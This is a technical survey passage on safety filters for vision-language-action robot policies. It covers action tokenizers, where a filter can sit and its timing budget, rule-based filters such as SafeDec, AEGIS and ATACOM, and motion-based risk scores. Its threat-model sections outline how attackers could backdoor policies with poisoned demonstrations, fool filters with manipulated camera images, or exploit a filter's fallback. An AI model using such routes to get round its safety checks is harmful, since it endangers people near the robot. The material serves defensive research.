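# Filtering the action tokens of robot policies, and why probabilistic filters miss new attacks

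## How a robot policy produces action tokens and where a filter sits

An action filter is software between a robot's control policy and its motors. It receives the movements that the policy proposes and passes them on, changes them or blocks them. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the drawer", and output robot movements. Engineers usually build a VLA by further training a model that already handles text and images. Many VLAs therefore output movements much as a chatbot outputs words, as tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A token that represents all or part of a movement is an action token.

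Rule-based filters enforce a stated constraint, such as a speed limit or a zone that the arm may not enter. Probabilistic filters score how risky or unusual an action is and intervene when the score passes a threshold set from data. They can catch dangers for which nobody wrote a rule, and some come with a statistical bound on their error rate. That bound depends on new cases resembling the data used to set the threshold, and attackers have an incentive to produce cases that don't. What a filter can do also depends on the form of the policy's output and where the filter sits between the policy and the motors.

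### One control step

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) established the design of this class of models and gave the class its name. It wrote each robot action as a short string of whole numbers and trained a vision-language model to produce these strings as well as ordinary text. At run time, the camera takes a picture, and a visual encoder turns patches of it into vectors. The language model receives these vectors with the instruction. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of the whole sequence is the product p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) · …, where every factor is also conditional on the image and the instruction. A decoder then converts the tokens into a movement of the robot's hand, a low-level controller works out the joint motions needed, and the motors carry them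 out. The camera then takes the next picture and the loop repeats.

RT-2 outputs eight numbers per step. Three give the hand's displacement, three give its rotation, one gives the gripper's opening, and the eighth ends the episode. Each continuous quantity falls into one of 256 equal bins. One of the underlying language models had no convenient tokens for these bins, so Brohan and colleagues overwrote its 256 least used tokens. They also used a simple form of constrained decoding, restricting sampling to valid action tokens whenever the model was controlling a robot.

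*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, that keeps most of this scheme. Its actions have seven movement dimensions and no termination number. Its bins span the 1st to 99th percentiles of the training movements instead of RT-2's minimum to maximum, so a few extreme demonstrations don't make every bin wider.

Suppose that the training range for forward displacement runs from −0.05 to 0.05 metres. Each bin is then 0.1 / 256 metres wide, or about 0.39 mm. Counting bins from 0 and taking the middle of each, the decoder computes

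displacement = −0.05 + (bin + ½) × 0.1 / 256.

Bin 200 gives a forward movement of about 2.8 cm. Bin 255, the last, gives just under 5 cm, so no token in the vocabulary stands for a movement of 20 cm.

The vocabulary therefore already acts as a partial filter, because it keeps each movement within the range of the training data however badly the policy goes wrong. Movements within that range may still be too fast for a robot working next to people, but a check for absurdly large steps would rarely fire. The danger comes mostly from the sequence of movements and the context in which they happen. OpenVLA completes about six steps a second on one high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, twelve tokens in a row from the last bin would carry the hand about 60 cm in two seconds, though each could also occur in ordinary work. Similarly, lowering the gripper by 2.8 cm is routine above an empty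 table but would cause a collision if a glass stood 1 cm below.

Even a check that takes the surroundings into account can approve a bad move. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the check on the next movement but leaves the policy no chance of finishing its task safely. The policy's own probabilities are a poor guide to avoiding dead ends, because it can assign a higher probability to one action than to another that offers better odds of safe completion. The definition depends on the policy, since another controller might still be able to finish the task safely after the same action.

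### When one token shapes a whole chunk

Binning works poorly for fast, fluid motion. A two-armed shirt-folding robot that takes 50 commands a second, each with 14 movement dimensions, needs 700 tokens for each second of motion. Neighbouring tokens are then so alike that a model can score well in training by copying the previous one. Many policies instead predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements output together. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy uses a new picture. Newer tokenizers compress the chunk.

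Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, adapted the mathematics behind JPEG images. They first rescale each movement dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data fall at −1 and 1. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the H values a₀, …, a_{H−1} of that dimension as weights on H cosine waves, from a flat line (k = 0) to a rapid wiggle:

weight_k = Σₜ aₜ cos[πk(t + ½) / H], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

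The tokenizer multiplies the weights by a scale factor and rounds them to whole numbers, which turns most of them into zeros. It orders the results from the slowest waves to the fastest, then merges frequent runs into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a compression method also used in language models. This shortens the second of shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53.

Decoding reverses these steps. Each weight scales a wave that spans the entire chunk, so changing the flat wave's weight shifts that dimension throughout the coming second. Unlike bins, this method has no built-in limit, so a sum of individually ordinary waves can leave the range from −1 to 1 unless the software clips it. The number of tokens also varies. *SCALE* (2026) contrasts OpenVLA, which emits seven tokens per control step, with π0-FAST, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that emits sequences of varying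 length from a vocabulary of 2,048 action tokens.

The first few FAST tokens matter far more than the rest. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) built a tool that lets a person steer a robot arm by replacing some of π0-FAST's tokens, and the policy then completes the sequence. They put four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to place "the block" in it, without saying which. When they replaced only the first token, the arm took the block on the side the user chose in 38% of trials. When they replaced the first two, it did so every time, although a full sequence had 8 to 36 tokens. Replacing two tokens later in the sequence gave the user's direction less effect, but the policy still put a block in the bowl.

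Several tokenizers from 2026 make individual tokens even harder to interpret. In *ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight tokens describe 32 movements. Each token corrects a draft of the whole chunk, and the correction depends on the draft so far. The same token can therefore produce different motions, so a list of forbidden tokens would be meaningless. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) describes a tokenizer in which every possible token sequence decodes to some movement, so a filter cannot rely on attacked output being malformed.

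Unfamiliar token sequences are also weak evidence. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, found that policies in ordinary operation routinely produce sequences that never occur in the encoded demonstrations. Some of these decode to good movements, but others can decode to large errors, and the usual training objectives don't limit how large those errors can be. A filter for compressed tokens therefore has to decode them first and judge the resulting movement.

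*ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a tokenizer that again links tokens to specific moments in the motion. It builds motion from a fixed set of small relative movements and releases each step as soon as its tokens are complete, using on average 8.8 tokens per second of hand motion. For an arm that moves at up to 1.2 metres a second under 15 commands a second, 17 such movements per axis are enough to keep the decoded path within 5 mm of the original. A filter can then check each step again, though with less of the upcoming motion available. Checking single steps may still miss errors that build up over time. When demonstrations were encoded with FAST and replayed in the paper's tests, each movement was accurate to within 1 mm, yet the hand drifted about 40 mm over an episode.

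### Policies with no action tokens

Many current VLAs do not choose actions from a token vocabulary. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that decode tokens, policies that compute continuous movements with an added output network, and policies that use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement through a series of small refinements. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) associates token prediction with early VLAs and the refinement of noise with more recent ones. Token policies are still being developed, however, as the tokenizers of 2026 show.

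A flow-matching policy such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 outputs a chunk of numbers and no list of rival tokens with their probabilities, so a filter that relies on those probabilities cannot work on it. A filter can instead check the finished chunk or intervene while the policy is refining it. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) intervenes during refinement, scaling back each step so that the movement stays within a set of permitted actions, which engineers must specify beforehand.

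### Three places for a filter

The earliest place for a filter is inside decoding, where it acts on the token probabilities before the policy selects an action. There the filter has access to the probability of every alternative, and it can steer the policy to another action without stopping the robot. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) changes the policy's action distribution as little as possible while ensuring a chosen degree of compliance with a rule about the robot's path over time. Nguyen and colleagues rank a small set of candidate actions by the policy's probabilities, the predicted safety margin and an estimate of what the robot could still do after each one. To save time, they do this only when an initial check raises an alarm, so the ranking cannot catch an action that passes the check but leads to a dead end.

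A filter that runs during decoding has little time per token. Pertsch and colleagues report that π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk, typically 30 to 60 tokens, or between 12 and 25 milliseconds per token. The policies that Zhan and colleagues timed take closer to 2 or 3 milliseconds per token. A filter can identify which dimension of the action a binned token controls, but with FAST tokens it would have to predict the movement from an incomplete sequence.

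A filter can also sit after decoding, where it receives the whole chunk as physical movements. It can add up the steps, follow the path and compare it with earlier chunks. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a system for controlling a robot in additive manufacturing, works this way. A remote server predicts eight movements, and the computer at the robot decodes and checks them. If a movement fails the check, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and either requests a new one or halts. A new request is quick, since the server needs only 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, not counting the network. But it may not help against an attack if the server receives the same manipulated picture again.

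The time available for a filter depends on how long the robot's current chunk lasts. A controller that runs at f commands a second uses one action every 1/f seconds, and the next chunk must arrive before the current one runs out (*vla.simd*, 2026). *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) reports that π0.5, running at 20 commands a second, replans every ten steps, or every 500 milliseconds, and takes 221 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a consumer graphics card. That leaves about 280 milliseconds for a filter before the robot falls behind schedule.

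A filter should not use all of that time, because every millisecond of checking makes the robot act on an older picture. Liu and Thapa Magar measured the effect of such delays in 4,000 simulated episodes. They counted a safety violation when the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or applied more than 150 newtons to something it should not press on. From the usual camera angle, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the share of episodes with a violation from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera rotated by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. They delayed the policy without testing a filter, but waiting for a filter ages the picture in the same way. A slow filter may therefore cause harm itself, especially in scenes that the policy already handles poorly.

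A filter that needs a complete chunk also removes the advantage of a streaming tokenizer, which lets the policy release each movement before the rest of the chunk is ready. In a test where the clock ran at 20 Hz without waiting for the policy, Dong and colleagues' policy succeeded in 91% of tasks when it released each movement immediately, and in 73% when it held the same predictions until the chunk was complete.

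The last place a filter can sit is just before the motors, where it handles one command at a time. The form of the policy's output no longer matters there, and the filter can use the robot's actual position and speed at that moment, which the policy did not have when it planned the chunk. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) puts a safety layer there that requires the robot's current state, a model of how commands change that state, and constraints written as known formulas. Such a layer does not receive the instruction or the policy's plan unless engineers supply them.

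The filter has one control period to run, which is 50 milliseconds at 20 commands a second. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 49 milliseconds on a workstation with two professional graphics cards. It changes each command by the least amount needed to keep the gripper clear of obstacles, but does not protect the rest of the arm. Computing the new command takes 11 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time is spent finding the obstacles in the camera image. A learned filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) took more than four times the 50 milliseconds available, and its experiments could run because the simulator paused while the filter computed.

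### How to count a filter's mistakes

A filter's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Both error rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a probabilistic filter gives four harmless chunks risk scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three harmful chunks scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

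| Filter intervenes above | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 0.45 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and most use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs. The harmful chunk with score 0.3 scores higher than two harmless ones, the chunk with 0.5 higher than three, and the chunk with 0.9 higher than all four. The total is 9 of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases, but a working filter also needs a threshold, and a good ranking is of little use if the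 threshold is badly set.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per chunk or per episode, so the two kinds of rate can't be compared directly. A robot that replans every half second goes through 7,200 chunks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per chunk would make it stop or change course without cause about 72 times an hour. In a 14-second episode, which has 28 chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 25% if the alarms were independent.

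### Who the attacker is

The attacker wants the robot to move harmfully, or to freeze when it should act, and works by manipulating what goes into the policy. Li and colleagues divide attacks by their timing. During training, an attacker may slip altered demonstrations into the data, which developers often gather from unvetted sources. This can create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Once the robot is in use, an attacker may control part of the scene in front of the camera, the image itself, the wording of the instruction or, for policies that use them, the robot's joint readings. An action filter can help only if the attacker cannot tamper with its code, its threshold or the motor controller, since anyone who can rewrite commands after the check can bypass it. The attacker may still be able to manipulate the filter's inputs. Park and colleagues' filter locates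 obstacles with the same cameras as the policy and takes the robot's intended target from the policy's internal attention, so a manipulated picture could mislead both the filter and the policy. Some attackers don't know the filter exists, while others use knowledge of how it works to mount an adaptive attack.

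## Filters that enforce fixed rules on actions

A rule-based filter compares each proposed movement with a constraint that an engineer wrote beforehand. This check does not depend on recognising an attack, so the filter treats a dangerous command the same way whether a backdoor, a misleading instruction or an ordinary mistake produced it.

The simplest such filter clips commands to fixed limits. For a joint that may turn no faster than v_max, it computes

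v_safe = min(max(v, −v_max), v_max).

Position limits work similarly. At 20 commands a second, each command lasts 0.05 seconds, so a joint that is 0.02 radians from its end stop can turn toward it at 0.4 radians a second at most. Both checks need only the joint sensors and a few constants.

Clipping can change the direction of a movement as well as its speed. Suppose a policy outputs a hand velocity of 0.6 metres a second forwards and 0.2 to the left, and the limit is 0.3 on each axis. Clipping each axis separately gives 0.3 and 0.2. The hand now moves 34 degrees left of straight ahead instead of 18, and could hit something that the original movement would have missed. Halving both original speeds would meet the limit and keep the direction. Neither method takes the surroundings into account, so a filter that protects objects or rooms also has to predict where a movement leads.

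### Removing tokens that would break a rule

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) builds such a prediction into decoding. It works on navigation policies that steer a wheeled robot by choosing from a short list of actions, such as driving 20 cm forwards or turning 30 degrees. An engineer writes the rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for requirements on measurable quantities over time. For example, "always stay outside region R" is written G ¬R, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". Other rules in the tests forbade the robot from entering one region before visiting another, or from returning to a region after leaving it.

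At each step, the policy gives every action i a score zᵢ, called a logit. A softmax function normally converts these scores directly into probabilities, with pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). Before this conversion, SafeDec runs every candidate action through a simple dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next position and heading. It then adds the predicted state to the path driven so far and evaluates the rule on the whole path, because a rule such as "never return" depends on where the robot has been.

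The strict version of SafeDec sets the logit of every violating action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The soft version uses the rule's robustness r, a number that is positive when the path satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks it, and that grows with the margin. For a forbidden region, r can be the distance to its edge. The soft version then adjusts each logit:

new zᵢ = zᵢ + β · exp(α · rᵢ),

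where α and β set how strongly safety counts against the policy's preferences.

Suppose a robot stands 10 cm from a forbidden region, and the policy gives probabilities of 0.7 to driving forwards, 0.2 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right. Driving forwards would take it 10 cm into the region, so r is −0.1 for that action and 0.1 for the turns. The strict version leaves probabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.33. With α = 5 and β = 2, the soft version gives 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26. The soft version keeps the forbidden action available because the dynamics model may be slightly wrong, so an action that appears to cross the boundary by a little may be harmless.

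Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions in simulated homes with three policies, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer. They compared both with a conventional filter, which acts only after the policy has picked an action, replacing any that breaks the rule with a default such as turning on the spot. The table below shows the results over 200 episodes for the rule "always stay outside the marked regions". Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that obeyed the rule, then the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

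| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Replacement after the choice | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| SafeDec, strict | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
| SafeDec, soft | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

Results were similar for the two other rules in the main comparison. Strict SafeDec always satisfied them, but its task success rate was 1 to 10 percentage points lower than with no filter. Its success rate was still 0.5 to 5 points higher than with replacement, because it uses the policy's own ranking to choose among the permitted actions. The soft version satisfied the rules in 83% to 96% of episodes and usually reduced task success less than the strict version did.

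The soft version is much weaker against an attacker than these numbers suggest, because its adjustment is finite. If a manipulated picture raised the policy's probability of driving forwards from 0.7 to 0.999 in the example above, the same α and β would lower it only to 0.992, whereas the strict version would set it to zero. Kapoor and colleagues tested no attacks, but these results follow from the formula.

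SafeDec can also add protection to a policy already trained for safety. On SafeVLA, which was trained with penalties for dangerous behaviour, strict SafeDec cut the measured safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82%. To test the effect of a wrong dynamics model, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree to every step, and compliance fell only slightly. However, random errors partly cancel out, so the test is weaker evidence for a robot whose wheels always slip the same way.

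The method suits policies in which one token represents a complete movement. A decoder cannot predict the next state from a single candidate token in OpenVLA or FAST.

### Looking further ahead than one step

Some rules need a longer view. A robot that must reach its charger within 60 steps can drive away from it for a while without breaking anything, until the remaining time is too short. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* handles such deadlines with a second policy, built only to satisfy the rule. For each candidate action, the filter simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the deadline. If the rule holds at the end, the action joins the permitted set S. The filter then rescales the original probabilities:

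p_new(a) = p(a) / (sum of p(b) over all b in S) if a is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Setting the probabilities of rejected actions to zero and rescaling the rest gives the distribution closest to the original, among all those that exclude the rejected actions, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Strict SafeDec rescales in the same way but differs in which actions it rejects.

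In the main test, the robot had to find a laptop while visiting three regions within 180 steps and staying out of the forbidden ones. The three unmodified policies never satisfied this rule, which they had not been given. With the filter, they satisfied it in all 200 runs. The filter also lowered task success, by an amount that depended on both policies. SPOC's task success fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one version of the second policy and to 59% with another. Flare's fell from 100% to 99% and 95.5%, respectively. The method's proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts, that the second policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position, and that the building is static and has a known floor plan.

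Looking ahead in this way keeps the rule satisfiable, but the robot may still be unable to finish its task. Nguyen and colleagues address these safe dead ends with what they call feasible-future decoding. In its simplest form, their ideal score for an action a is

score(a) = log p(a) + log Z(a),

where Z(a) is the probability that the policy, left to continue by itself, completes the task safely after a. If an action has probability 0.6 but only a 10% chance of safe completion, and another has probability 0.3 and a 50% chance, the second wins, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 exceeds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A dead end has Z = 0 and a score of minus infinity.

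Computing Z exactly would require simulating many futures, so the practical version estimates an action's prospects from the recent past. The alarm makes it consider alternatives when, for example, the policy is about to repeat an action that has already failed or led to a collision. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up, finding, and fetching an object. For each task they used a policy trained only to succeed ("base") and one also trained for safety ("safe"). They compared the method with a local decoder modelled on soft SafeDec, which considers the safety margin of the next movement but not what remains possible afterwards. Changes in task success are in percentage points.

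| Task and policy | Safety cost, no filter | Cost, feasible-future | Success | Cost, local decoder | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, base | 1.656 | 1.625 (−1.9%) | 0.0 | 0.931 (−43.8%) | −11.9 |
| Pick up, safe | 0.400 | 0.344 (−14.1%) | +0.6 | 0.256 (−36.0%) | −7.5 |
| Find, base | 7.965 | 3.385 (−57.5%) | −2.5 | 0.930 (−88.3%) | −10.5 |
| Find, safe | 1.120 | 0.855 (−23.7%) | 0.0 | 0.255 (−77.2%) | −3.5 |
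| Fetch, base | 15.052 | 10.779 (−28.4%) | +2.3 | 2.965 (−80.3%) | −18.0 |
| Fetch, safe | 3.465 | 3.006 (−13.3%) | −1.2 | 1.744 (−49.7%) | −20.3 |

The local decoder has the lower cost in every row, but its episodes were 4 to 38 steps shorter on average, and a robot that stops early has less time to hit things. In one episode, the robot had to find an apple. Without a filter, it failed with a cost of 23. With the local decoder it stopped early at a cost of 3, and with feasible-future decoding it reached the apple at a cost of 11. Which result is better depends on how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished task, and stopping early may be better near people.

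It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from considering the future. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off only the term that stands in for Z, mean cost was higher in four of the six settings but not in the other two. In the "find, base" setting, the term raised the cost and lowered success by 3 points. The alarm and the avoidance of failed actions may therefore account for much of the improvement. A separate trial that simulated actual futures at no more than one decision per episode raised the share of fetch tasks completed without any safety cost from 27.9% to 30.2%.

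### Changing a movement as little as possible

Once the policy's output is a physical movement, a filter can adjust it instead of choosing from a list. A projection filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the safety constraint.

A permitted command passes through unchanged, since nothing is closer to it than itself.

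The constraint often comes from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. Requiring h ≥ 0 at this instant would not be enough, because a fast-moving hand could be a millimetre away and unable to stop. The filter therefore limits how quickly h may shrink:

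dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero at the boundary and grows with h. With α(h) = 10h, a hand 5 cm from an obstacle may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second, and at 1 cm at up to 0.1. The distance then stays above h(0) · e^(−10t), which never reaches zero. At 20 commands a second, the hand can use up at most half of the remaining gap per command.

Suppose an obstacle is 2 cm straight ahead and the policy commands the hand to move forwards at 0.5 metres a second and left at 0.2. The filter limits the approach speed to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 metres a second, so it reduces the forward speed to 0.2 and leaves the leftward speed unchanged, and the hand slows down and slides past the obstacle.

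In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, AEGIS, for VLAs. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera image and names the object most likely to get in the way. A detector locates that object, and depth cameras on two sides supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely noise, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function measures the gap between the obstacle and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, and a positive gap means the plane separates the two.

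The adjustment itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds. In 1,600 simulated episodes with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's way, adding the filter to the policy π0.5 raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. The test counted any movement of the obstacle as a collision. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%, because obstacles that the unfiltered robot knocked over often fell on the object it was meant to pick up.

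About 22% of episodes still had a collision, despite the method's proof that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to the stages before the adjustment. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector sometimes marked the wrong region, and discarding points could make the ellipsoid too small. Parts of the arm behind the gripper also had no ellipsoid. Yet the computed barrier value h never fell below zero in the runs the paper plots. A monitor that checks only h would not detect a misplaced ellipsoid.

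*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS to cover the wrist and forearm with more ellipsoids and to track a moving obstacle in the camera image. Across six simulated conditions, most with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 65.6% of episodes without a filter to 27.3% with the extended filter. When the obstacle moved 5 cm and stopped, collisions occurred in 42.5% of episodes with an adapted version of the original AEGIS and in 25.3% with the extended filter. On a physical arm, the extended filter reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

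A different calculation underlies ATACOM, the safety layer in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*. Engineers write each constraint as a formula g(x) ≤ 0. For a joint with angle q, middle position q_mid and half-range Δq, the formula is

g = ((q − q_mid) / Δq)² − 1,

which reaches zero exactly at the two end stops. ATACOM adds to each constraint an extra variable for the remaining room, and the permitted states then form a smooth surface called the constraint manifold. Motion along this surface cannot cross a limit. The layer computes

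a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_error(s) + B(s) · a_policy.

The matrix B turns the policy's action into motion along the surface at the robot's current state s. The drift term compensates for changes in the constraints that occur regardless of the action, and the error term pushes the robot back toward the surface after a disturbance. These terms take little enough computation that the layer ran at 60 Hz while the policy supplied actions at 15 Hz.

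In pick-and-place tests on a physical arm with the policy π0, every run with ATACOM was safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. ATACOM raised average completion time from 23 to 25 seconds and changed task success little overall. Success rose in the easiest task because avoiding the table gave the gripper a better grasp. In a second test, another policy, Octo, played simulated air hockey after learning only from demonstrations that kept to the limits. Without ATACOM, Octo still broke the limits heavily. With ATACOM, it did not break them in 500 episodes and scored about as often.

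The gap between ATACOM's perfect record and AEGIS's 78% mainly shows how much these filters depend on correct obstacle positions, not that one calculation is better. In ATACOM's pick-and-place tests, the experimenters drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves to make them reliable, whereas AEGIS had to find its obstacle automatically.

### What the guarantee covers

The proofs behind these filters work by induction. Let C be the set of states that the rule permits. Suppose the robot starts in C, the filter receives the true state of the robot and the true positions of the obstacles, the dynamics model correctly predicts the effect of each command, and the filter can find a command that keeps the robot in C from every state in C. Then the robot will still be in C after the first command and, by the same reasoning, after every later one.

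A rule-based filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy. The written rule holds whether the proposed action results from a familiar image, a misleading instruction or a backdoor trigger that nobody has seen before. Rule-based filters have a major advantage over probabilistic ones because their guarantee needs no calibration data and does not require new cases to resemble old ones. However, the guarantee covers only the written rule, and it no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails.

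Real systems meet these assumptions only approximately. According to Agarwal, the deployed filter relaxes them by estimating shapes from images, holding each command for a full control period, approximating how the arm's links move, and updating the obstacle's position only every fifth step. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

Filters also differ in what they do when no command is permitted. Park and colleagues' filter stops the robot. The distribution-shaping filter hands control to its second policy. Agarwal's filter logs the event and executes the policy's original action, so an attacker who could cause this situation could bypass the filter. Stopping is therefore the safer default when the robot can stop without dropping or crushing something.

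### When the cameras are wrong

The assumption most exposed to attack is that the filter has the true positions. Suppose the software overestimates the distance h to an obstacle by e. The filter then keeps h + e above zero, which guarantees only that h is above −e. If e is 3 cm, a filter that works perfectly can let the gripper go 3 cm into the obstacle. If the software misses the obstacle entirely, the filter applies no constraint for it.

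Park and colleagues measured what happens when positions are badly out of date. They gave a filter the exact position of the obstacle at the start of each episode and never updated it, then moved the obstacle. Collisions occurred in the following shares of episodes in four groups of simulated tasks:

| Filter | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 48.5% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
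| Position fixed at the start | 62.0% | 50.0% | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| Position updated at every step | 29.0% | 14.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% |

In three of the four groups, the filter was practically useless when it used outdated positions. Neither these tests nor those of AEGIS included attacks on the cameras, but an attack that hides or shifts an obstacle in the picture would affect the filter in the same way as outdated positions. An attack that adds a nonexistent obstacle to the picture could make the filter block harmless movements and freeze the robot.

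Engineers can enlarge every obstacle by a safety margin, which restores the guarantee as long as the position error stays below the margin. However, they usually choose the margin from errors measured on ordinary images, and an attacker may cause larger ones. A rule-based filter that relies on learned perception therefore still depends on familiar data, even though its rule was meant to avoid that dependence.

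Some rules don't depend on camera images, so an altered image can't loosen them. A joint-speed limit, for example, uses sensors in the joints. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) extends this idea to collisions with an architecture called FEARL. It uses images and language to help decide which object to approach, but only measurements such as laser distances or the robot's position to decide whether a movement is safe. An attack on the camera could still send the robot to the wrong object, but it could not increase the wall distance used in the collision check. The guarantee then depends on the range sensors, which an attacker would have to spoof separately.

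### Harm that breaks no rule

Even with perfect sensors, a filter enforces only the constraints it is given. AEGIS constrains the gripper's distance from one named object. It fits no ellipsoid to a second glass on the table, so the arm may knock that glass over. The command that opens the gripper does not affect h, so the projection leaves it unchanged, and the robot could drop a heavy pan on someone's hand without violating any constraint. A policy under attack could also carry a knife along a collision-free path and put it in a toy box.

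Engineers could write a rule against each of these acts once they had thought of it, but the ATACOM paper acknowledges that listing all constraints in advance is not feasible for open-ended tasks. Stricter rules also interfere with useful work. Agarwal notes that a keep-out zone around a hazard does not suit tasks in which the robot has to touch the hazard.

Fixed rules can also miss freezing, because a robot that stands still breaks no speed limit and enters no forbidden zone. A rule with a deadline, such as reaching the charger within 60 steps, can catch some freezes, but only for goals that engineers can express as positions and times. Some designs add a learned risk score to the fixed rules because other judgments, such as whether a pan is above a hand or whether a knife belongs in a particular box, depend on the meaning of the scene.

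## Filters that estimate how risky an action is

A probabilistic filter's ability to detect risky actions depends on the inputs to its risk score and the examples used to fit it. For example, if the score uses only joint commands, the same commands get the same score whether the arm is carrying a knife or a spoon. Existing filters compute their scores from the motion, the policy's uncertainty, a classifier's output for the proposed action chunk, or the policy's internal activations.

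### Statistics of the motion

The scores that take the least compute use only the commands being sent to the motors. Gupta (2026) tested several of them in *How VLAs Fail Differently* with SafeContract, a toolkit that takes about 13 microseconds per step and needs no access to the policy. It uses conformal prediction to set limits from demonstrations and a CUSUM test to add up unusual steps.

The tests covered 450 simulated episodes and three policies. VQ-BeT, which chooses movements from a learned set of discrete tokens, and Diffusion Policy, which refines noise into a movement, each pushed a T-shaped block onto a target in 200 episodes. ACT, which outputs chunks of continuous actions, used two arms with 14 joints in total to transfer a cube in 50 episodes. All three policies are small, with 38 to 262 million parameters. Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0.

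The most useful score was the reversal rate, the share of commands at which a joint changes direction. If a joint receives movements of 3, 2, −1, 2 and 3 degrees, it reverses at two of the four transitions, a rate of 50%. Jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and momentum coherence measures how well each change in the commands lines up with the previous one. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting task failure, measured over 100 episodes for each of the first two policies and 50 for ACT.

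| Score | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Momentum coherence | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Time spent stalled | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A high reversal rate usually means the robot is wavering instead of making progress. Jerk works well for VQ-BeT because jumps between its discrete tokens make the motion rough, whereas Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps even when it is failing. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since ACT had a different task.

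Speed violations predicted failure poorly for all three policies. ACT broke its speed limits about 37 times per episode, about equally often in successes and failures. For Diffusion Policy, the violation score did worse than guessing because successful episodes contained larger movements. A speed limit is still useful because it caps how hard an arm can hit something.

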